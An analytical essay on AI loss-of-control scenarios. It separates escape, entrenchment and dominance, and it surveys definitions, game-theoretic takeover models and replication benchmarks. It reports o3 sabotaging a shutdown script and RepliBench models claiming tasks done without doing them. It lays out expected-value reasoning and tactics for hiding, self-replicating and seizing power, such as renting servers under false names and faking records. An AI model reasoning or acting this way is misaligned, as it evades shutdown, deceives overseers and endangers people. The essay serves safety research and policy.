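# Escape, entrenchment and dominance as separate goals for a misaligned AI

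## The three aims and the time each would need

Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Much of the concern is about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard reason to expect trouble from such a system: an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and resists interference, so a sufficiently goal-directed AI will tend to do all three. It could do so through cyberattacks, for example, by breaking into other computers to run copies of itself there or by attacking the networks its overseers would need to stop it.

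How long a misaligned AI would have to stop humans from intervening depends on the goal of its attack. An AI that aims only to run somewhere else might finish in the time it takes to copy a very large file, but one that aims to end humanity's power to overrule it would have far more to do.

A 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, illustrates the gap. The group gave language models tasks in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and checked whether they would let it shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not end it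 for every model.

By disabling the script, o3 gained the chance to carry on with its task. The script governed only the sandbox, and the model ran on OpenAI's computers, so people could still shut it down at any time. A more capable model trying to survive permanently would first have to get hold of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and move them to a machine able to run them. Finding such a machine would be an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than small ones. If the copy started up, the model would have escaped. To stay escaped, it would want more copies, with different hosts, and money to pay for them. To be safe from humans altogether, it would have to stop everyone who could still find those machines from shutting them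 down.

### What counts as success

These are three separate aims, and the labels below are a convenience for keeping them apart. Few published works use them.

| Aim | What counts as success | What would undo it | What still threatens the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | It runs where its overseers cannot at once shut it down | Someone finds the machine and cuts its power, connection or account | The developer, the host, the police, an unpaid bill |
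| Entrenchment | It holds computing power, money or helpers that humans cannot remove within a reasonable time or at an acceptable cost | People find a cheaper way to remove it, or decide to pay the price | Governments prepared to shut down networks or power; rival AI systems |
| Dominance | Humanity can never again overrule it, whether or not people survive | Nothing that humans can do | Breakdowns, worn-out hardware, rival AI systems |

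Whether an AI is entrenched depends partly on how much disruption people would accept to remove it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts possible human responses by how much they would shut down. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre. Class 1 measures take out cloud regions or stretches of the network. Class 2 measures switch off power and production, and would probably affect billions of people through lost food, water and medical care. An AI that only Class 2 measures could remove is secure against any government unwilling to order them. It would be less secure against a country whose food and medicine supplies could survive the shutdown. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing such supplies, partly because doing so makes drastic action easier to authorise.

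Removal can also fail after it seems to have worked. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When authorities appear to be relaxing their measures, the program restarts the model with a prewritten prompt. The revived system might be very slow, and setting it up would take long preparation and many stolen credentials. Still, the example shows why stopping an AI may not undo its entrenchment.

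Dominance goes beyond even very secure entrenchment because humans could not regain power, whatever they were willing to sacrifice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Such a lead need not involve killing anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three forms of disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales described in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to obtain desirable things. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future, though everyone could stay alive and fairly comfortable. Any of these would amount to dominance if it were permanent.

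Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A cyberattack that stopped food deliveries for a month would greatly reduce people's control, but it might not help the AI behind it, which also needs working power stations. The damage an attack does is therefore a poor guide to whether the attacker is gaining control.

### Two clocks

Overseers can fail to stop an AI because they have not detected it, or because they have detected it but cannot act. Dwell time, a term from computer security, is how long an intruder stays in a system undetected. The disruption window is how long an attack keeps humans from responding effectively.

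Against either clock stands the required time, T: how long the AI would need, undisturbed or undetected, to complete a given aim. If W is the time available on the relevant clock, the aim succeeds with probability

Pr(W ≥ T).

Nobody knows W or T exactly, so each has a spread of possible values. If the two are independent, the calculation takes each possible required time t, asks how likely W is to last at least that long, and weights the answer by the chance that t is the true requirement:

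Pr(W ≥ T) = Σ Pr(T = t) × Pr(W ≥ t), summed over all values of t.

Comparing the time an aim needs with the average time before detection is misleading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten intrusions are detected after one day and the tenth goes unnoticed for a year. The mean dwell time is then about 37 days, so an aim that needs 30 days looks feasible and one that needs 300 days looks hopeless. Both would succeed one time in ten, because only the year-long intrusion leaves enough time for either. The chance of completing a long project therefore depends on how often very long intrusions occur.

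It is doubtful that W and T are independent, because a more capable AI would probably both hide better, which lengthens W, and work faster, which shortens T. W also varies with the aim, because different people are on guard against each one. A company's security team might stop an escape by revoking one password, whereas whole states would resist a bid for dominance.

These periods can also run one after the other. An AI might work in secret until it was discovered, and only then attack. Its total time would be the dwell time plus the disruption window, plus any time people lost by hesitating. That delay could be considerable, since Gruetzemacher's scheme requires people to verify an incident before they respond to it, and Class 2 measures call for extremely high confidence and the highest level of political approval. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worry that because AI systems act faster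 than people can, there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain anything in the gravest cases.

A hidden AI may therefore not need to disrupt anything. If its dwell time already exceeds T, attacking the power grid or the telephone network gains it nothing and would probably harm it, since blackouts alert everybody and can take down the data centres it runs on. For example, a model might rent servers under false names, pay for them with earnings from freelance programming, and break nothing. Its overseers would keep their phones, networks and legal powers throughout, but would have no reason to use them. Sceptics often reply that people repair the damage from cyberattacks before an attacker can build much on it. They may be right about the disruption window, but their argument does not apply to dwell time.

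Secrecy is likely to lengthen T, however, because an AI that must avoid notice can take only what nobody will miss. Some steps also cannot stay hidden. A government will notice when its orders no longer work, for example. Escape and a good part of entrenchment could in principle happen entirely within the dwell time. A bid for dominance would probably have to become visible at some point, unless people had already handed over so much power that there was none left to seize.

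### Official definitions and the question of recovery

Published accounts of loss of control tend to grade harm or the difficulty of recovery, and do not use the time each aim would need. The most authoritative texts disagree about recovery.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The longer passage in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also lists possible sources, including misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which international experts write with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, used a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear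 path to regaining control".

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research concluded that a loss of control need not be irreversible under the Code's definition, whereas the International AI Safety Report's wording implies that recovery is impossible or at least very difficult. Read literally, the Code's definition has already been met, for example when a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant this. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one deleted database is very unlikely to have that effect.

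The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose writing group included Stix, now refers to scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The new wording clearly covers entrenchment, which was debatable under the old phrase, but it still excludes an escape that somebody can easily end.

Other definitions of loss of control vary more widely, as the o3 experiment shows. Under a bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, any AI system that subverts shutdown mechanisms counts, so o3's sabotage would qualify. It would arguably also qualify under the definition of Uuk and colleagues, who ask whether developers can still reliably predict or steer the system. It falls far short of the definition in the Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 policy proposal, under which an AI must become so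 capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". A claim that loss of control is likely or unlikely means little unless the speaker says which definition they are using.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

Faced with this disagreement, Stix and colleagues turned to the scenarios that researchers actually describe. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then plotted the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing further unintended actions from the AI and by halting the process it has already set going. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

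score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, the cost of the extinction scenarios, scores 100. The cheapest of the 12, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

The taxonomy divides this range into three degrees. Deviation covers harm that is relatively easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale. The dollar figure is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. None of the twelve scenarios fell under deviation. Eight were bounded: two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of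 mass manipulation. The other four were strict, and all ended in human extinction.

Escape, entrenchment and dominance do not fit these degrees well, mainly because of how the axes were scored. Stix and colleagues found it hard to put a separate cost on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, on the ground that the two are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. An AI that has spread through thousands of machines but has so far harmed nobody belongs far off the diagonal, with very low severity and very high persistence. Judged by its cost to date, it would count as a deviation, the degree reserved for events that are easy to contain.

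The bounded degree mixes escape with entrenchment. In one of its examples, CyberChain Reaction, an AI locks human administrators out of critical systems while hospitals and ports barely function. People eventually take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. The AI holds out for a while, but whether it ever entrenches itself depends on how long the removal takes and what people have to give up to do it, and a bounded rating doesn't specify either.

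Strict loss of control is the nearest category to dominance, but it centres on extinction. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", so the chart has no point for a humanity that survives but can never again overrule its machines. Their definition would allow such a point, since it gives extinction only as an example of permanent catastrophe. Extinction also does not guarantee dominance in any useful sense. An AI that released a lethal pathogen before it could run power stations by itself would leave no one to overrule it, but it would shut down when the grid failed. Cost is a sensible measure for an official deciding which disasters to prepare for, but it gives little indication of how much time an AI would need.

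### Gradings by entrenchment and by warning signs

Gruetzemacher's scheme comes closer. He first separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, which is roughly the line between entrenchment and dominance. He then places hostile AI systems on a grid according to their strategic capability and entrenchment. A weak system with no foothold is a "nuisance rogue", and o3 in its sandbox was at most that. A highly capable system that has just broken free is in the "self-exfiltration window", when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has no backup yet. This is escape before entrenchment, and Gruetzemacher expects the window to be short. A swarm of modest agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and home devices is entrenched through numbers, so on this grid entrenchment does not require extraordinary intelligence.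 Only the last box, a capable and deeply embedded "rogue AI", resembles the adversary in most takeover stories.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead grade the warning signs, on a scale modelled on terrorism threat levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any sign of loss of control. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research settings, such as the o3 result taken alone. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behaviour. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments, and Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm or evidence of strategic concealment. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work. The chart also marks a threshold beyond which operators cannot restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We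 Knew Would Happen Is Happening* later assigned Level 2 to a group of incidents in which AI models broke out of their intended limits and acted on real systems.

The scale's levels rise with what people have noticed, which suits an escape that somebody catches or an attack that causes a blackout. An AI that entrenched itself undetected would not raise the level until its dwell time ended, and the level might then jump several steps in a day.

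## Strategic arguments: does lasting survival require defeating humanity?

Many arguments about AI takeover treat escape, entrenchment and dominance as one project. On this reasoning, an AI that escapes its developer still faces threats from everyone else, so it will keep going until nobody can threaten it. If that is right, an AI with no realistic way to defeat humanity has little reason to escape, and people can expect it to behave until it is strong enough to win. Otherwise, an AI might attack much earlier, for a much smaller goal than defeating humanity.

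### From staying switched on to taking over

The argument starts from instrumental convergence, philosophers' term for the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. For example, an AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes both need electricity.

The argument for dominance needs a further claim, that no AI is secure while humans keep their power. People could find it years later and shut it down. They could also build a second AI with different goals, which would compete with the first for computers and energy and might be stronger. Small risks add up for an AI whose goal extends over centuries. If people have a 2% chance of finding and removing it in any given year, it has about an even chance of lasting 34 years and only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Such an AI might therefore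 judge that defeating humanity is better than trying to evade it indefinitely.

But the yearly risk might not stay at 2%. An AI that keeps spreading may become so hard to remove that the risk is soon negligible. Entrenchment alone would then give it most of the safety it wants.

An AI that needs power to achieve its goals also may not seek it. In a passage quoted in the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that more power would help toddlers and toads achieve their goals too. It doesn't follow that toads are disposed to disempower humanity. To show that AIs would seek power, some researchers have offered mathematical proofs that doing so is the best policy for a wide range of goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines two of these attempts, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and one by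 Alexander Turner and colleagues, and argues that neither is enough to support that conclusion.

### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more explicit case for expecting all-out conflict. They model humans and AIs as two players in a game. These AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful. Humans can reliably control a weaker system, and a much stronger one could overpower humanity at little risk to itself, but an AI in the wide middle range might win or lose a fight.

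The conflict starts with ordinary business decisions. If 40% of a model's goals overlap with its developer's, and 80% of a replacement's would, the developer will want to delete or retrain the old model. Current law allows this because it treats an AI as the property of the company that made it, and governments would probably take the developer's side if the model resisted. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. But an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from everybody else, so Salib and Goldstein assume that whoever attacks will try to defeat the other side permanently.

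The payoffs in their game are as follows, with the AI's first in each pair.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing just its own move.

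Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects four assumptions: a successful attacker gets to use what the loser would have consumed, fighting destroys some of it, striking is better than waiting to be struck, and a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games. In an assurance game, for example, each side would attack only if it expected the other to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

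A more serious limitation is that the players have only two moves. An AI could also copy itself to servers nobody knows about, which would neither attack humanity nor leave the AI at humanity's mercy. Suppose hiding is worth 1,500 to the AI when humans attack and 2,500 when they don't. Attacking is still the AI's best reply if humans don't attack, but hiding is now its best reply if they do. If humans still do best by attacking in every case, then in equilibrium they hunt for an AI that hides and does not fight back.

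Those extra numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein could reply that hiding only postpones the fight. But the prediction of all-out war would then depend on what happens to hidden AIs later, which the payoffs don't cover.

### Why neither side could trust a truce

Humans and the AI would both gain from a promise to leave each other alone. Salib and Goldstein argue that such a promise would be worthless even if the law recognised it as a contract. If the AI broke it and won, there would be no court to hear a lawsuit, and perhaps no human to bring one. If humans broke it, the AI would no longer exist to sue. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help either, because it already expects deletion.

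A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. In a second version of the game, humans cannot simply destroy the AI, but they can still make it work almost entirely for their benefit. If the AI goes along with this, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. Peace holds, though on poor terms for the AI, because the AI would get only 1,000 from war and humans would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone.

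A small change in the payoffs can make this arrangement unworkable. Suppose that a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, because wars are a little more destructive. Humans and the AI then have 3,999 to divide between them. The AI needs at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need at least 3,000, so no division satisfies both.

Even with the more favourable payoffs, the AI would have to believe that humans would keep respecting its rights. Each protection burdens humans, which gives them a lasting reason to withdraw it. That reason is stronger if AIs are becoming more capable, since humans might prefer defeating them now to facing them later. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the "Thucydides Trap", in which an established power starts a war to stop a rising one from overtaking it. An AI that expected humans to think this way would again face the payoffs of the first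 game.

### What trade might change

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Courts can enforce small bargains even though they cannot enforce a peace treaty. If an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time and the buyer refuses to provide it, a judge can order the buyer to do so while both parties still exist.

In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and exchanges can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, so a player who expects trading to last that long does better by continuing to trade.

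This calculation leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would, in general, simply mean that more exchanges were necessary. With a constant discount, that is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is greater than 0.9994. At one exchange per day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20% a year would never find trade worth more than a successful attack, however long the trading lasted. A fear that the other side might attack tomorrow would have the same effect as impatience. Bigger gains from each exchange would relax the condition, and Salib and Goldstein do expect the long-run gains to be enormous.

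Even when peaceful trade is a possible equilibrium, mutual war remains one too, because attacking is still each side's best reply if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that humans intend to cooperate. They accept that the scheme would fail against an AI that could win with almost no losses, or one that had nothing left to gain from human labour.

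Salib and Goldstein would give AIs legal rights, and with them a degree of entrenchment, in the hope that the AIs will not want dominance. An AI with a bank account and a legal claim to its servers holds resources that people can't lawfully take away. It might spend the money on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on the AI not increasing its power to harm humans, and they think the rights would reduce the danger on balance. That judgement depends on whether a moderately secure AI would have enough to lose by seeking dominance.

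### When a takeover would be worth attempting

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to think about that question in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), where an AI compares its favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do without taking over. Even an AI with some reason to want power would choose takeover only if it preferred the whole plan to the whole alternative.

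The comparison arises only under certain conditions. The AI must make plans, let them guide its behaviour, and stick to them. Takeover must be among the plans it considers. The AI must also care about outcomes in the world far enough into the future for a takeover to succeed and the resulting power to be useful.

The last condition links how far ahead an AI's goals reach to how long escape, entrenchment and takeover each take. A later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025), notes that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. An AI whose task is to make a company grow over five years has plenty of time to escape, and perhaps to entrench itself, but it gains nothing from a takeover that would take ten years. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for building AIs that care about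 an unlimited future, but thinks training could make them care about it by accident.

For an AI that meets these conditions, he lists five things that affect the decision. A simple formula captures most of the idea, if the AI's reluctance to lie, steal or kill along the way counts as a fixed cost. The AI attempts a takeover if

p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B.

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is how much it values the world after a successful takeover, F is how much it values a failed attempt, I is its reluctance, which Carlsmith calls inhibition, and B is how much it values the best benign alternative.

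Carlsmith suggests that older arguments for AI risk mostly assumed an AI so powerful that p, its chance of successfully taking over, was close to 1. The consequences of failure then hardly matter to the AI's decision. Inhibitions matter less too, because an AI with many routes to power can probably find one it has no qualms about. Even a slight preference for being in charge is then enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make one paperclip and takes over the world to be extra certain that it has. Carlsmith notes that this plan would look much less appealing if a failed attempt carried even a 1% risk of getting the paperclip destroyed. He compares this to how few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

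The same comparison applies to smaller acts, such as an AI copying itself to another computer or interfering with shutdown. The best reason for treating the aims separately is that each act has its own chance of success, rewards and penalty for failure. Carlsmith does not separate them completely. He allows that AIs might at first want only more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, but he expects takeover scenarios to reach a point where AIs aim at takeover directly. He also observes that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing.

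His framework has critics on both sides. One commenter on the 2024 essay expects AIs with alien values to place almost no value on any benign alternative. On this view, attempts to steer such AIs towards harmless plans would produce plans that look harmless but shift power towards the AI. That would amount to entrenchment in stages, each too small to provoke a response.

In the same discussion, Matthew Barnett argues that takeover might be a bad choice for an AI even when it is easy. An AI that wanted paperclips could sell its labour and buy a gigantic number of them, whereas war is wasteful and would mean fighting other AIs as well as people. Barnett adds that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to overthrow each other, history would contain far more attempts than it does. The historical comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no human has ever been able to seize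 the whole world easily. His peaceful alternative also requires that AIs can keep what they earn, and Salib and Goldstein point out that current law does not allow this.

In a reply to another critic, Carlsmith says he knows of no clean argument that AIs will seek power in dangerous ways if they can't take over very easily. He mostly sees a list of difficulties, which become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

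### Hiding or fighting: a worked example

A hypothetical AI can comply with its overseers, escape and hide, or try to gain dominance. Compliance is certain to succeed and is worth 20 to the AI. Hidden survival is worth 50, dominance 100, and failure 0.

| Option | Value if successful | Chance of success | Expected value | Expected value if people later find half of all hidden AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
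| Comply | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Hide | 50 | 0.6 | 30 | 15 |
| Bid for dominance | 100 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 |

At first the AI hides because a bid for dominance is too likely to fail, even though it would value dominance twice as much. But if people later find half of all hidden AIs, hiding is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 × 50 = 15, and the bid for dominance becomes the best choice.

Even a chance of later discovery well below one half can make fighting the better choice. If d is that chance, hiding is worth 30 × (1 − d), which drops below the 25 that fighting is worth once d passes one in six. With the 2% yearly risk from earlier, that happens after about nine years. An AI that needs to stay hidden for only five years should therefore hide, whereas one that needs to stay hidden for fifty should fight, even if both have the same chances of success and want dominance equally badly.

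Getting better at finding hidden AIs could therefore push one of them into a bid for dominance. But if its chance of winning were 0.15 instead of 0.25, the bid would be worth 15, and the AI would comply once hiding became too risky. In this example, searching for hidden AIs works well only if people also make dominance hard to achieve.

The example assumes that the AI knows all the odds, cares only about expected value, and loses everything if someone finds it, including whatever it achieved while hidden. An AI that disliked gambling might comply in every column of the table. An AI with moral inhibitions might do the same. If the violence involved in a bid for dominance lowered the bid's expected value by more than 5 points, the AI would prefer compliance in the last column.

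The least realistic assumption is that the AI chooses only once. It could hide first and fight later. If its later bid had a chance q of success, and it acted before anyone found it, the combined plan would be worth 0.6 × q × 100. This beats an immediate bid if waiting raises its chance of winning from 0.25 to more than about 0.42. Hiding might well do that, since the AI could use the time to earn money, copy itself or recruit people.

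*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a sequence in which AIs first acquire a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without fear of shutdown. They might get human allies to rent it for them, or fake their activity records so that a company believes its machines are doing ordinary work. From there they make money, buy more hardware and develop weapons. People might notice that the AIs wanted autonomy and were behaving unethically, but be unsure how serious the threat was. By the time they were sure, the headquarters might be dangerous enough that nobody wanted to attack it, as is already true of many small countries.

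Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, so his essay argues about what AIs could do and leaves their motives for another time. He shows how an AI could pass through entrenchment on its way to dominance. An AI that wanted only a secure headquarters would look much the same from outside for quite a while.

### How big an advantage an AI would need

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is the usual threshold for dominance. The term refers to an ability, so an AI could have such an advantage and never use it. Whether it has one also depends on its opposition. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a ruler might have to be safe from future attacks as well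 as present ones.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities improved very suddenly. He does not think this is obvious, because such an AI would appear in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AIs, some of which might be guarding it, and rival developers would not be far behind.

Carlsmith considers a broader danger harder to avoid. In what he calls a global vulnerability condition, humans stay in charge only because people manage to block the AIs' routes to power or because the AIs choose not to take them. No single AI has to be able to win alone, since several could join forces, or each could stop obeying at around the same time without any agreement between them. He acknowledges that these scenarios need more explanation. Someone who predicts a joint rebellion has to say why AIs with different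 goals would share the gains rather than strike a deal with some group of humans.

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) lowers the threshold further. It defines a "major strategic advantage" as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. Great skill in cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people might be enough to give an AI this advantage, even if it were not superhuman at everything.

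Sotala argues that it can be rational for an AI to start a war it will probably lose, because waiting can be worse. Suppose that an AI has a 10% chance of taking over today, but a rival AI is catching up and will cut this to 5% by next year. If the first AI is determined to try at all, it should try now. In one of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", a series of mediocre systems attack for this reason and cause enormous damage before people contain them. Sotala also suggests that a rebellious AI might not want to take over the world, and might want only to act more freely and protect itself from stronger AIs. Escape or entrenchment would satisfy it, though large numbers of people could still die if it used violence to achieve either.

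A major strategic advantage is a flawed measure of an AI's ability to survive because it counts deaths. Governments with large nuclear arsenals have had this advantage for decades, but killing ten million people has never been a way to make oneself safe. An AI that did so would probably lose whatever tolerance it had enjoyed. The advantage is more useful as a threat, because if removing the AI might kill millions, people may decide to leave it alone. It would then be entrenched without having carried out an attack. The threat would be less convincing if the AI still relied on people to keep its power stations running.

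### Losing the ability to change the outcome

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when the people trying to prevent an AI takeover can no longer do much about it. That point could come years before an AI openly takes power.

An AI could gain control without attacking anyone. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a company. Because its advice has never been wrong, nobody will risk their job by ignoring it, and the AI ends up running the company while still officially confined. Kokotajlo offers more extreme possibilities in his exchange with Barnett. AIs might invent an ideology so persuasive that people accept starvation to feed a growing robot economy, or they might bribe politicians to legalise factories whose waste heat eventually boils the oceans. Neither of Kokotajlo's examples includes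 a disruption window that a forecaster could measure.

The idea also means that the time an AI needs to achieve dominance can overstate how long humans have to stop it. Suppose an AI needs ten years to build industry that runs without people, but after three years so many companies and officials depend on it that no government would dare to remove it. If that dependence never lessens, humans have only three years to act, and anyone who compared humanity's likely response time with the ten-year figure would be far too optimistic.

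Barnett objects that persuasion and propaganda are very hard to tell apart in such speculative scenarios, and he prefers to argue about violent or unlawful takeovers. He concedes that his case against takeover, which depends on the losses war causes, does not cover a peaceful takeover in which people gradually hand over control.

Nobody can observe a point of no return, so a forecaster can always claim that it has already passed or is still to come. It may also be less final than the name suggests, because governments have drastic options that they would not consider in ordinary times, such as the widespread power cuts in Gruetzemacher's Class 2. A government that would never black out a region over a few suspicious servers might do it after a massacre, so an AI that relied on people's reluctance to remove it could lose that protection once it became violent.

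## Controlled tests of replication and resistance to shutdown

Whether a misaligned AI would rather hide or fight matters little if it cannot escape its developer. Several research groups have tested the main skill it would need to escape, autonomous replication, which means setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. In the most demanding of these tests, models have gone from a single instruction to a running copy on undefended machines in about an hour. This is much of what escape requires but much less of what entrenchment requires, since an entrenched copy must also keep running.

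### The parts of replication

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests released in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four capabilities. An AI must obtain its own weights from where its developer stores them, get a copy running on a new system, and obtain money or computing power. It must also keep its access to the new machines and stay out of human control for long periods. Escape depends mostly on the first two capabilities, and entrenchment mostly on the last two.

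The Institute, a British government body, wrote 65 tasks in 20 families and tested seven leading models on them. The tests ran in a sandbox with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 families on the hardest variants.

Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time still has a chance of

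1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

of succeeding at least once. This is a reasonable way to score an AI that can practise unnoticed. It flatters one whose first failed attempt to copy its weights would set off an alarm.

The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity document, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. They therefore fell short at the very start of an escape and in much of what entrenchment requires.

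Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, since models sometimes reported finishing a task without having done anything, and some detected that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. But a model that passed every task might still be unable to carry them out in sequence. The Institute uses the benchmark mainly to rule out replication, reasoning that a model that cannot do every part probably cannot replicate.

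### Copying to a machine the researchers supplied

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested self-replication from start to finish. They connected each of 32 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to software that let it type commands on a computer. They told the model to replicate itself in a second container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine. A trial succeeded if the model and its software were both running in the new container and answered a greeting.

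Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 systems succeeded at least once. The best two, built on Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded in seven trials. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in three. Pan and colleagues left out models such as OpenAI's because a "copy" of one would stop working if the company switched off its servers.

The time limit was 40 minutes for models with up to 30 billion parameters and two hours for larger ones. Pan and colleagues compare this limit to the time before a human supervisor notices that the AI is escaping, which makes it a stand-in for dwell time. But they based the limits mainly on how long the files took to copy, so the results don't show how likely a real supervisor would be to notice within two hours.

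The systems also had a lot of help. The researchers supplied login details for the service that provided containers, a target with a suitable processor, a folder holding the weights, and scripts for starting the model. But they withheld step-by-step instructions and left some necessary software off the list so that the systems had to work out what was missing.

Critics replied that this proved little, since ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and here an AI had copied files to a machine it was allowed to use, with ready-made scripts to run them. The criticism is right about escape, because the AI faced no barriers. The comparison with viruses is weaker, because a virus stops when it meets a system its author did not plan for, whereas these models installed missing software and corrected their own mistakes. Their copies could in principle do the same. Ten trials are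 also too few to show that the systems that never succeeded are unable to replicate. A system with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

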